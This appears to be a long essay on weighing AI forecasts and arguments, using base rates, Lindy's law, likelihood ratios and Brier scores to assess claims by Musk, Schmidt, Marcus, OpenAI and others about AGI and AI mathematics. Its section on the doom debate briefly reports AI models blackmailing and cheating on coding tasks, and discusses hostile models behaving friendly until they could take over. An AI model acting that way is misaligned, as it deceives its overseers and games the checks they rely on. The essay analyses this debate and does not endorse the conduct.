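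Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He agreed that counting years is right for asteroid strikes, which are about equally likely in any century. But inventions build on earlier inventions, so a new doomsday weapon was far more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in some century 186,000 years ago. His best guess was therefore that about 15% of humanity's technological and economic progress had happened during deBoer's life, counting a doubling the same in a small economy as in a large one. History contains two transformations as big as the one he had in mind, the arrival of farming and of industry. If each had a 15% chance of falling within a given lifetime, the chance of seeing such a change is roughly 30%.

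These ways of counting call for very different amounts of evidence before the claim becomes as likely as not:

| Way of counting | Starting probability for one lifetime | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| By years | 0.03% | About 3,000 |
| By people (about 7% of all humans so far are alive today) | 7% | About 13 |
| By progress | 30% | About 2.3 |

Alexander's method suits inventions better, though the answer depends heavily on what he counts as progress. But if the 30% is spread evenly over a 100-year lifetime, any three-year period gets only about 1%. So even on Alexander's figures, deBoer's assumption is a sensible starting point for a claim about 2029. Very little of Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 can therefore come from history, and nearly all of it must come from what he has seen AI do.

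Alexander thinks observations should overwhelm a starting probability. The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a baby who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. One of deBoer's readers made a similar point about flying. Crashes are extremely rare, but their rarity shouldn't reassure passengers who have just seen a wing come off.

### Always predicting no change

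DeBoer's assumption also has a good record, since tomorrow usually is mostly like today. An example from Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, explains why such a record can mislead. Suppose a worldwide pandemic or some other great catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. On average it will take 50 years to arrive. Until then, a forecaster who says 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%. Their average Brier scores would look like this, with someone who always says 50% for comparison:

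| Forecast made every year | After 49 quiet years | After a catastrophe in year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.0196 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 2% outscores the one who says 0% only if the catastrophe happens, and then only slightly. By then, anyone who relied on the 0% forecast would have made no preparations. The chance that the first 20 years pass without a catastrophe is about two in three, so a forecaster could wrongly put the risk at 0% for all that time and still have a perfect score.

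People who predict an upheaval every year do no better in the table. The forecaster who always says 50% does more than ten times worse than the one who says 0%, even after the catastrophe happens.

Sempere also worries that practice teaches good forecasters habits that help on short-term questions but may hurt on long-term ones, such as assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think." Forecasters who can't tell where an intuition came from won't know when to drop it.

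### Test scores and general competence

Before observations can overcome a low starting probability, someone has to decide which observations count. In February 2026, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes their case as resting on current models having reached gold-medal standard in olympiads and being able to solve PhD-level problems in several fields. In a Turing test, where people chat by text and guess whether they are talking to a human, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The four academics think critics ask too much of machines, since we call people intelligent even though no one knows everything or avoids every mistake.

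Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, answered that general intelligence has always meant flexible, reliable competence across many situations, including new ones. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions. Companies also have strong financial reasons to train models on the tests or on very similar material, and those models can do worse when the real situation differs only modestly from the test.

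Their best evidence is an experiment in which models and people judged news sources. The two often gave the same final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even if the material they were given included warnings about the uncertainty. A benchmark that recorded only the final ratings would have missed this difference, which would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to use the models on hard cases.

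Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing on economics. They cite studies from 2023 for the claim that even the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but those studies can't describe the models of 2026. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years. That is a forecast, so it can't show what AI can do now. They point out that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns, but firms can be slow to make use of a capable technology.

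Some philosophers go further and say that good performance could never be enough to show intelligence. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough look-up table could answer any typed question without being intelligent. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to draw different conclusions from the same behaviour in a human and in a computer. Similarly, a shopper who can recognize fruit at a glance should look harder after learning that many people have been making convincing fakes.

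That may be right about intelligence, but for forecasts about work, the inner process matters only if it changes what the system will do next. For example, a translator can lose work to a system that is just an enormous look-up table.

How much general competence a reader should demand therefore depends on the claim. Somebody who says AI can replace any office worker needs to show that it can handle unfamiliar problems, and a list of test scores isn't enough. The claim that AI will speed up AI research is narrower, so METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast is directly relevant, whether or not the same models could run a school or a shop.

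### Treating a trend as the default

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander puts the burden of proof on sceptics. They often say that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster at first and then flattens out. Alexander agrees, but says that this doesn't tell anyone when the curve will flatten. He thinks sceptics who expect AI to stop short of some level should explain what will stop it and show that they have worked through the obvious factors, such as how fast companies are building data centres.

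For anyone who has no such explanation, he recommends Lindy's law. This says that a process nobody understands will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. His version of the law then gives:

chance that the trend lasts at least *t* more years = 7 ÷ (7 + *t*)

The chance of at least two more years is 7 in 9, or 78%, and the chance of at least seven more is 50%.

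Alexander supports this with cases in which forecasters predicted a plateau too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters did the same for new solar power. In early 2026 a team at the Wharton School argued that METR's time-horizon curve was about to flatten. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, that same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the old trend. Those two models are good evidence against an imminent plateau, though they can't show where the curve will end.

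These cases have the same weakness as deBoer's list of failed prophecies. Alexander picked them because the plateau didn't come, so they don't show how often one does. He also describes a plateau that did come. The air speed record rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster.

Lindy's law also depends on the date from which a trend's age is counted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If the trend changed shape when those models appeared in 2024, it was only two years old in 2026, and its chance of lasting another two years is 50%, not 78%. The law also can't be used to predict whether the next change will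 be a speed-up, like the last one, or a slowdown.

So the default assumption that a trend will continue needs a reason too. A trend should persist if its causes persist, and people can investigate whether they will. They can look at whether investors will keep paying for data centres, and whether researchers will keep finding new ways to train models. Even enthusiasts use this kind of knowledge to decide which trends to extend. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 post, reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in a single quarter. At that pace it would have reached about $800 billion a year by the end of 2026. Lindy's law alone would not have ruled that out, but the post says it would be stupid to expect it, because hardly any company has ever earned that much.

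A sceptic who names a cause of delay has to say how long the delay will last. A common argument is that language models can never become AGI, so the field needs a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models, the last four of which came in 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024. Even if AI needs another discovery of that size, finding it might not take decades.

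### Acting without being convinced

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) says it is often unclear what philosophers mean when they confidently dismiss the dangers of AI. They might think the risk is negligible, or they might think it is real but that people should ignore it. Evidence about AI could settle only the first view, because the second is about how to act under uncertainty.

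Suppose there is a 5% chance of losing 100, and a precaution that costs 2 would remove the danger completely. The average loss without it is 5% of 100, or 5, so paying 2 is a good deal. The disaster is still 95% likely not to happen, and someone who buys the precaution doesn't have to believe otherwise. In general, a precaution is worth its price on average if:

probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost

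In this example the threshold is 2%, so somebody who puts the chance at 5% and somebody who puts it at 60% should both pay for the precaution. They don't need to settle their argument first. But if the precaution removes only a third of the risk, then at a 5% chance it saves about 1.7 on average, which is less than the 2 it costs.

The formula gets harder to use as the stakes rise. If the loss is 1,000,000 instead of 100, a precaution costing 2 is worth taking at a probability of 0.0002%. Nobody can say whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below a number like that. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such estimates with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. Anyone could repeat his sums, but there are no records of past extinctions by AI. The argument for precaution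 is stronger when it needs a probability of a few per cent, which people can at least debate using evidence, than when it relies entirely on the size of the disaster.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, imagines a superintelligent AI with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, and says nobody should build it until the risk is negligible. This precaution is harder to accept if waiting might lose the utopia for good rather than only delay it.

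Precautions can also remove the evidence needed to judge the forecast that prompted them. Sempere points out that a high estimate of some risk may lead people to reduce the risk. If nothing bad then happens, nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or the precautions worked.

### Claims that nothing could disprove

Even a case for precaution needs some reason to take the danger seriously. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AIs alien goals, and that sufficiently powerful AIs would kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their warnings impossible to test. They wrote the reply for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

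The critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book want a theory that makes predictions about today's weaker systems, and they couldn't find one in the book. They don't demand proof that a murderous superintelligence already exists. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount models' friendly behaviour on the grounds that companies train them to be friendly. They argue that a colleague who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

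Yudkowsky and Soares list some real cases of AI misbehaviour in an online appendix, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues call these human vices rather than alien ones. S.K. replies that GPT-4o's obsession with spirals was hardly human, and that a hostile current model would have no reason to try to take over because it could not succeed.

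If S.K. is right, hostile and friendly models would behave alike for now, so good behaviour would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and offer little reassurance. But if Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail as support for their theory, a test that looks for blackmail and finds none has to count against it, if only slightly.

One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to accepting only empirical evidence. Theoretical arguments can be good evidence. An engineer may know from a drawing that a bridge will fall, but that is because the theory has worked on other bridges. Barnett and colleagues are asking for that kind of support. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes the same position on evidence. It doesn't dismiss the danger, but it cautions against assigning doom a high probability. This seems right, because it is difficult to justify being 95% sure of a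 claim that is hard to test, even though the claim may be true.

Whether a claim is testable also depends on who disputes it. A pessimist who expects powerful, independent AI can test that view against somebody who expects AI to remain a modest tool. If the pessimist's opponent is an optimist who expects equally powerful but friendly AI, there may be no way to test either view until the end. Sempere thinks this is why discussions in late 2021 involving Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute didn't produce a string of $100,000 bets. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan doesn't solve the problem, since it tests only whether the world ends.

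Sceptics can also protect themselves with claims that no new data could refute, such as that AI progress will flatten out eventually. Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for flexibility, generality and reliability without saying how much of each would be enough, so they could dismiss any new result as another benchmark. Marcus was more exact when he agreed on ten tasks with Brundage, and so was deBoer when he listed his economic conditions. The Wharton team also deserves some credit for drawing a curve that new models' results could contradict, because that let people learn something from the team's mistake.

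## How optimists and sceptics argue, and which arguments carry weight

Few people who argue about AI in public plot a trend that the next model could contradict. More often they repeat a forecast, announce a breakthrough, mention what insiders believe, share a screenshot of an absurd mistake or laugh at the other side. A reader can judge each of these moves by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the speaker would be to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. A ratio of 1.1 should raise a 20% estimate that the claim is true to only about 22%, so the reader can more or less ignore the move, however forceful it sounds.

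### Repeating a forecast with a later date

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". On August 31, 2026, he posted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level "by the end of next year". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares the forecasts and says Musk quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027.

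Musk also changed the claim. The new forecast leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but it requires AI to beat people at every digital task, which may be harder. His dates have moved both earlier and later. Wadhwa and Marcus, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, noted in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029. He then moved the date about four years earlier and has since delayed it by two, so it is still before 2029.

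If Musk would have posted the latest forecast whether or not such AI was coming by the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio is 1 and readers should keep their earlier estimate. Successful bets against Musk don't show that his forecasts are evidence against what they predict, though some people read them that way. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Haters Have Found a Hilariously Easy Way to Make Money* describes a trader who has made over $36,000 betting against Musk's promises, including one about self-driving Teslas by the end of 2025. The trader made money because other traders took the promises too seriously.

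### Announcing a result before checking it

The mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of problems, many of which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how a modest claim about them grew. On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" one problem by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

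Bloom called that a dramatic misinterpretation, The Decoder reports. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published work he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) covers what happened over the next seven months:

| Date | Announcement | What checking showed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 solved 10 open problems | The solutions were already in the literature |
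| December 25, 2025 | AI solved Problem 333 | Erdős had published a resolution in 1977 |
| January 4, 2026 | AI solved Problem 728 | Nobody found an earlier solution, and a second AI tool verified the logic |
| May 20, 2026 | An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 | Nine mathematicians discussed and endorsed the proof in a companion paper |

Bubeck knew that GPT-5 had only searched the literature, but The Decoder notes that he too used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". Readers couldn't tell from the posts whether the model had looked up proofs or invented them. In May, OpenAI published the proof together with an assessment by nine mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a human had produced the proof, he would have recommended it for a top journal without hesitation. OpenAI could hardly have made that announcement if the proof had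 been wrong, so the announcement deserved a very high likelihood ratio.

Sceptics also concluded too much from the October mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called it the latest sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The mistake was good evidence that OpenAI's staff were careless with announcements, but it was very little evidence about what the company's next model could prove.

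A true announcement can still mislead people about how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures, so outsiders never learn how many problems the models tried. To measure a success rate, Bloom picked 68 open Erdős problems for their difficulty and interest, and five models got one attempt at each with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none. The models had to write every proof in a formal language that a computer can check, so these scores may understate their mathematical ability.

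### Appeals to insider knowledge

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, often speaks on behalf of people who know more than his audience. In an April 2025 speech, transcribed in *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore* (2025), he began a forecast with "We believe, as an industry" and said that within a year AI would replace the vast majority of programmers and match the best graduate students in mathematics. *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki) covers a speech Schmidt gave in Paris that July. He described a group he works with in San Francisco who had convinced themselves that the whole world would change in two to six years, but he rightly cautioned that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true."

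Insiders know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI, for example, disproved the unit distance conjecture with a model it hadn't released. But a consensus among a hundred insiders is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions, because the insiders have watched the same experiments and talked to each other. If such a group would agree on a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, their consensus doubles the odds that the claim is true. Agreement from another hundred members of the group adds little.

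By April 2026 AI had not replaced most programmers, but the forecast about mathematics had proved far more accurate. This may be because people in AI companies see early what a model can do, but have no special insight into how quickly other employers will reorganise around it. If so, insiders' testimony should count for more on what AI can do than on how it will affect jobs.

### A single striking failure

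AI systems have recommended gluing cheese to pizza, told people to eat at least one small rock a day, and said that "strawberry" contains two Rs. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, points out that the people asking these questions already know the answers and want something funny to share, so a correct reply would disappoint them. Sarkar doesn't mind that people share these examples for attention or that publications use them to get clicks, but thinks researchers should stop using them because they can undermine concern about real failures.

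If a model gives an absurd answer to one question in 10,000 and people ask it ten million questions, it will give about 1,000 absurd answers, and the funniest will spread. A model a hundred times as reliable would still give about ten. A reader is therefore about as likely to see a screenshot of an absurd answer from either model, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and one screenshot is little evidence of how reliable a model is.

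A failure that anyone can reproduce is stronger evidence. Models reliably miscounted letters because they receive text in chunks instead of letter by letter, which was a real weakness. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, which Marcus drafted in mid-2025, lists many such weaknesses. Language models had trouble telling the time, comparing decimals and following the rules of chess, and a $55 Atari console could beat one at the game. The variety of these failures is good evidence that the models of 2025 lacked general competence. It is weaker support for his conclusion that forecasts of AGI in two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", since those forecasts depended on how fast the weaknesses would disappear.

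One example can refute a claim that allows no exceptions, but it is weak evidence of what usually happens. A single court case invented by an AI refutes "AI no longer makes things up", and the unit distance result refuted "AI can't do original mathematics".

### Raising the bar after a success

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The headline of Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* added that mathematicians weren't impressed. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus called the unit distance result "Clearly impressive" but shared the writer Cal Newport's suspicion that OpenAI had been marketing a new model more than advancing mathematics.

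On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but had learned little from it. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) reported that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only because of a controversial loophole.

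These are reasonable things to say about each result, and critics are allowed to ask new questions. But they are being evasive if they use a new question to avoid admitting that AI has answered the old one. A reader can check whether the critic asked the question before the success, and Marcus does well on this test. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) responded to another large batch of OpenAI proofs in October by asking how the system worked, how often it failed and whether it could do anything outside mathematics. He had asked about methods, costs and generality after the olympiad 15 months earlier. He also said the new system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever trick that works only where a computer can check the answers, so people know what evidence to look for next.

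The complaint about understanding is harder to weigh, because an optimist could count an unreadable proof in AI's favour while a mathematician counts it against. In Paris, Schmidt defined superintelligence as AI that can prove something true in a way no human can follow. The Navier-Stokes proof doesn't meet that definition. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

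### Ridicule, and the forecast Marcus called a fantasy

In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, Marcus (2025) and the computer scientist Ernest Davis dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, calling the idea of AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year "pure fantasy".

The article's reason was that only one theorem of middling importance had ever come from an AI working alone, and that was in 1996. This base rate was a sensible starting point, but the same article contained evidence that it was about to become useless. The best earlier model had averaged 13 points out of 42 on the olympiad problems in an independent test, and the new systems scored 35. Schmidt also had an argument that didn't depend on his contacts. He thought AI would advance quickly in mathematics because it could generate unlimited practice material there without human help.

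OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months after the article. In July 2026 an Anthropic employee announced that Claude had helped him find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning. The Navier-Stokes problem was resolved in September, a result that Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* ranks with Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov.

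Whether this makes Schmidt right depends on what a mathematician's job includes. He was right within the year if he meant that AI would prove theorems that world-class mathematicians would be proud of. Shortly before the Navier-Stokes announcement, Schneier argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI was "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academics, though he called some of its results stunning. His claim could still be true if the job includes choosing good questions and explaining the answers.

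Suppose Schmidt was 80% sure of both his one-year forecasts and Marcus gave each of them 1%. Counting mathematics as a success and programming as a failure, Schmidt's average Brier score is 0.34 and Marcus's is 0.49. Both are worse than the 0.25 that somebody would get by saying 50% each time. Marcus did worse than Schmidt because "pure fantasy" implies near-certainty, which the Brier score penalises heavily when it is wrong.

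Ridicule has a likelihood ratio near 1 because people laugh both at absurd ideas and at ideas that only sound absurd. Claims about an opponent's state of mind have the same problem, since even a correct account of why people believe something leaves open whether it is true. deBoer accuses Alexander of "rank irrationalism". An UnHerd columnist asks how much of the renewed confidence in AI is social contagion, borrowing "mass psychosis" from the AI researcher François Chollet. Optimists make such claims too. In Sadki's summary, Schmidt's message is that people who still debate whether AI is a fundamental change "have already lost the race". Carrigan, himself a critic of language models, worries in *The ugly pathologisation of 'AI boosters'* (2025) that "AI booster" will come to mean anybody who doesn't fully share the critique.

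### Comparisons with earlier booms

After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Fortune (2025) listed signs of a bubble. An economist had warned that the share prices of the largest technology companies no longer reflected their earnings, and data centres were contributing as much to US growth as consumer spending.

Signs of an investment bubble are evidence about whether investors are overpaying, not about how capable AI will become. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the internet went on to transform shopping, news and much else. If investors get carried away over most transformative technologies and also over many that disappoint, a boom is weak evidence of which kind AI is. The UnHerd column has better evidence when it cites a study in which 95% of companies' AI pilot projects produced no positive return. That study concerns what AI was doing for its users,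 although it covers only the systems of 2025.

Schmidt made an optimist's version of the argument in Paris. He said that most executives expect overcapacity within two or three years and expect somebody else to lose the money, which he called "a classic bubble". But he added that he had never seen software fail to use up the available hardware. Even if that happens again, it might do little to help investors. Telecoms companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and people eventually used the capacity, but by then many of those companies had gone bankrupt.

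### Motive

In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus says that Tesla's shares trade at nearly 400 times earnings because Musk is a master of hype, and that Altman, Amodei and Suleyman have learned from him. Company leaders do gain when investors and recruits expect a lot from AI, but critics also gain from an audience that wants to hear the opposite. Marcus himself has a popular newsletter and a book called *Taming Silicon Valley*. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw quotes an essay that accuses some academics of relabelling the industry's wildest promises as risks and winning grants to study them.

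A speaker's motive matters because it affects how likely they are to make a claim when it is false. Suppose a chief executive would say that AGI is close 95% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so hearing the statement should raise a 20% belief to 23%. If somebody with nothing to gain would say it 60% of the time when true and 15% when false, the ratio is 4 and the belief should rise to 50%. Statements against the speaker's own interest therefore deserve special attention. Marcus calling an olympiad score "Awfully impressive" is stronger evidence than the same words from OpenAI, and Schmidt's remark about a bubble is stronger evidence than the same remark from a critic.

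A speaker's motive does not refute their argument. Musk supported his 2024 forecast by saying that the amount of AI hardware was growing tenfold about every nine months, which others can check by counting chips. Motive is still a reason to look for what the speaker left out, since someone can mislead an audience using only true facts. The same care applies to a critic's list of failures and to METR's reports on companies it depends on for access.

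### How the press repeats forecasts

*The Free Press Journal's 'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* tells readers little about Musk's record as a forecaster. It mentions that he has made aggressive predictions before, but leaves out his 2024 forecast for 2025. It also warns that nobody has independently verified the new claim, but no forecast can be verified when it is made. One sentence giving the 2024 forecast and its date would have helped readers more than this warning.

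Marcus makes the same complaint about the Financial Times' coverage of Suleyman and about The Information, which covered Musk's predictions about a billion humanoid robots without examining his record. He thinks Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist did better when she challenged Musk, as did Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker when he challenged Altman. He says political reporters routinely ask about motives and track records.

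*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes how technology, media coverage, public opinion and regulation shape one another until people share an inflated idea of what a system can do. Reporters can help correct this by giving the track records of the people they quote, and they should include sceptics. An article that quotes Marcus on whether AI can do science should mention what he said about mathematics, and one that quotes Schmidt on mathematics should mention what he said about programmers.

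### Excuses for failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. He asked some of them beforehand how likely various outcomes were if their own view was right and if a rival view was right, so he could calculate how much each result should change their confidence in their view. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that experts whose forecasts failed changed their confidence much less than their earlier answers required, while those whose forecasts came true seldom questioned the test.

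Tetlock found that the experts relied on the same few excuses when their forecasts failed. They said that only the timing was off, or that the event had almost happened. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 nearly succeeded. Others blamed a shock that nobody could have foreseen, said the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or argued that their mistake was better than the opposite one.

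The debate about AI has examples of the first two on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said in 2016 that deep learning would clearly beat radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Marcus notes that the number of radiologists has kept growing. A defender can say that Hinton was merely early, and sceptics who expect a crash in AI shares can say the same each year there isn't one. Amodei's reply about AI-written code, that his forecast was true on many teams, amounts to saying that it almost happened. Sceptics have the opposite excuse, that AI only just succeeded. Mathematicians were already closing in on Navier-Stokes, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that people and AI models produced the solution together. Both points are correct, but someone who had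 said AI was decades from contributing to such a result would still have been wrong.

Excuses about timing can also be true. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18 months. If we likewise triple the 20 months Musk gave in April 2024, his forecast doesn't fail until April 2029. A forecaster who wants that much margin should state it when making the forecast. Otherwise a missed deadline can be excused indefinitely, and the forecast is no use to anyone who had to plan for 2025.

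### Signs of an honest revision

People who change their minds for good reasons usually leave their old forecast where others can find it and explain what changed and by how much. Musk's one-sentence post of August 2026 did none of these things.

Todd did all of these things. He linked to an archived copy of his March 2025 article and judged that about three of its informal forecasts were on track and three or four were too slow. In a later forecast, he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027. He explained that he had set many of his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and the faster one had continued. These errors were fairly easy for him to admit, because underestimating AI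 suits a writer who argues that AGI may be near. But he also reported the one forecast that might prove too high, which was $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

Kevin Barreto, the undergraduate who announced the false solution to Problem 333, had more to lose. He admitted the mistake on the same website, said it was the second time he had fallen for this, and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. Ten days later he and his collaborator had a solution to Problem 728 that held up. Weil's deletion stopped a false statement from spreading, but it also removed the statement from the record, where a visible correction would have kept it. AI 2027's revised dates are published beside the old ones.

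Admitting an error has some value even without numbers. Eric Schmidt doubted AI while running Google, but later said "I was proven completely wrong" (Hackett, 2017, *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*). Marcus could make a similar admission about Schmidt's forecast. He could link to his own July 2025 article, explain why one theorem since 1996 was a poor guide to the following year, and give the probability he now puts on AI doing comparable work in physics or biology.

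## Scoring the record of a person or a publication

In the same speech, Schmidt made a forecast about mathematicians that held up well and one about programmers that failed. A reader who has heard of only one will trust him too much or too little. People mostly repeat a forecaster's best and worst forecasts, so a fair score has to include the ordinary ones too.

### How to grade a set of forecasts

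A grader should start by collecting every forecast the person made over some period, including those in old interviews and minor posts. It is best to write the grading rules next, before looking up the results, because a vague forecast is easy to read generously once the outcome is known.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has worked roughly this way since 2018. Each edition ends with about ten forecasts, each naming an event, a threshold and a deadline about 12 months away. A year later the authors publish a grade with a one-line reason, and they never edit the original wording. Because they grade themselves, they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial credit they award.

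Direction, size and date need separate grades, because a single verdict hides what kind of mistake a forecaster made. *2025 in AI predictions* marked two forecasts false, though their errors were very different. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. One of those problems, Navier-Stokes, was solved in September 2026, so he was right about the direction of AI progress and about nine months off on the date. Another forecaster said that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs in six more months, which was wildly wrong about the size of the effect.

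*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains a milder error. It correctly predicted very fast growth in AI revenue but put the figure too high. Aschenbrenner expected revenue to be running at about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion.

The forecaster's stated confidence also affects the score. McLau's 60% gets a Brier score of 0.36, while a forecast of 100% would have scored 1. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made her forecasts easy to score by giving each one a probability. In January 2026 she chose five areas, such as games and mathematics. In each she named a task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She graded all ten in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

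Of the five easier tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, and had probably made a simple visual novel. Cotra found no good example of a coherent four-minute film or of a child's birthday party organised by an AI, although according to one of the two AI models she used, such a party had probably happened without anyone documenting it. AI had clearly failed at most of the harder tasks, such as planning a wedding for 100 guests. The result was less clear for one of them, writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper alone.

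If the year had ended in August, her average Brier score would have been 0.16 with the paper counted as a failure and 0.22 with it counted as a success. Lower scores are better, so both beat the 0.25 she would have got by always saying 50%, but counting that one ambiguous result as a success raises her score by more than a third. The August count of completed tasks can only rise, because a task that AI has done stays done and the others still have until December 31. Anyone who audits such forecasts before their deadlines will therefore count successes before failures.

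The last step is to compare the record with how a simple forecast would have done on the same questions. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so AI 2027 missed by 10.5 points, while a prediction of no change would have missed by 2.5. The scenario did much better on revenue. It predicted that OpenAI's would reach $18 billion a year, and the real figure was about $20 billion. Forecasters in a survey predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue.

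### The State of AI Report since 2018

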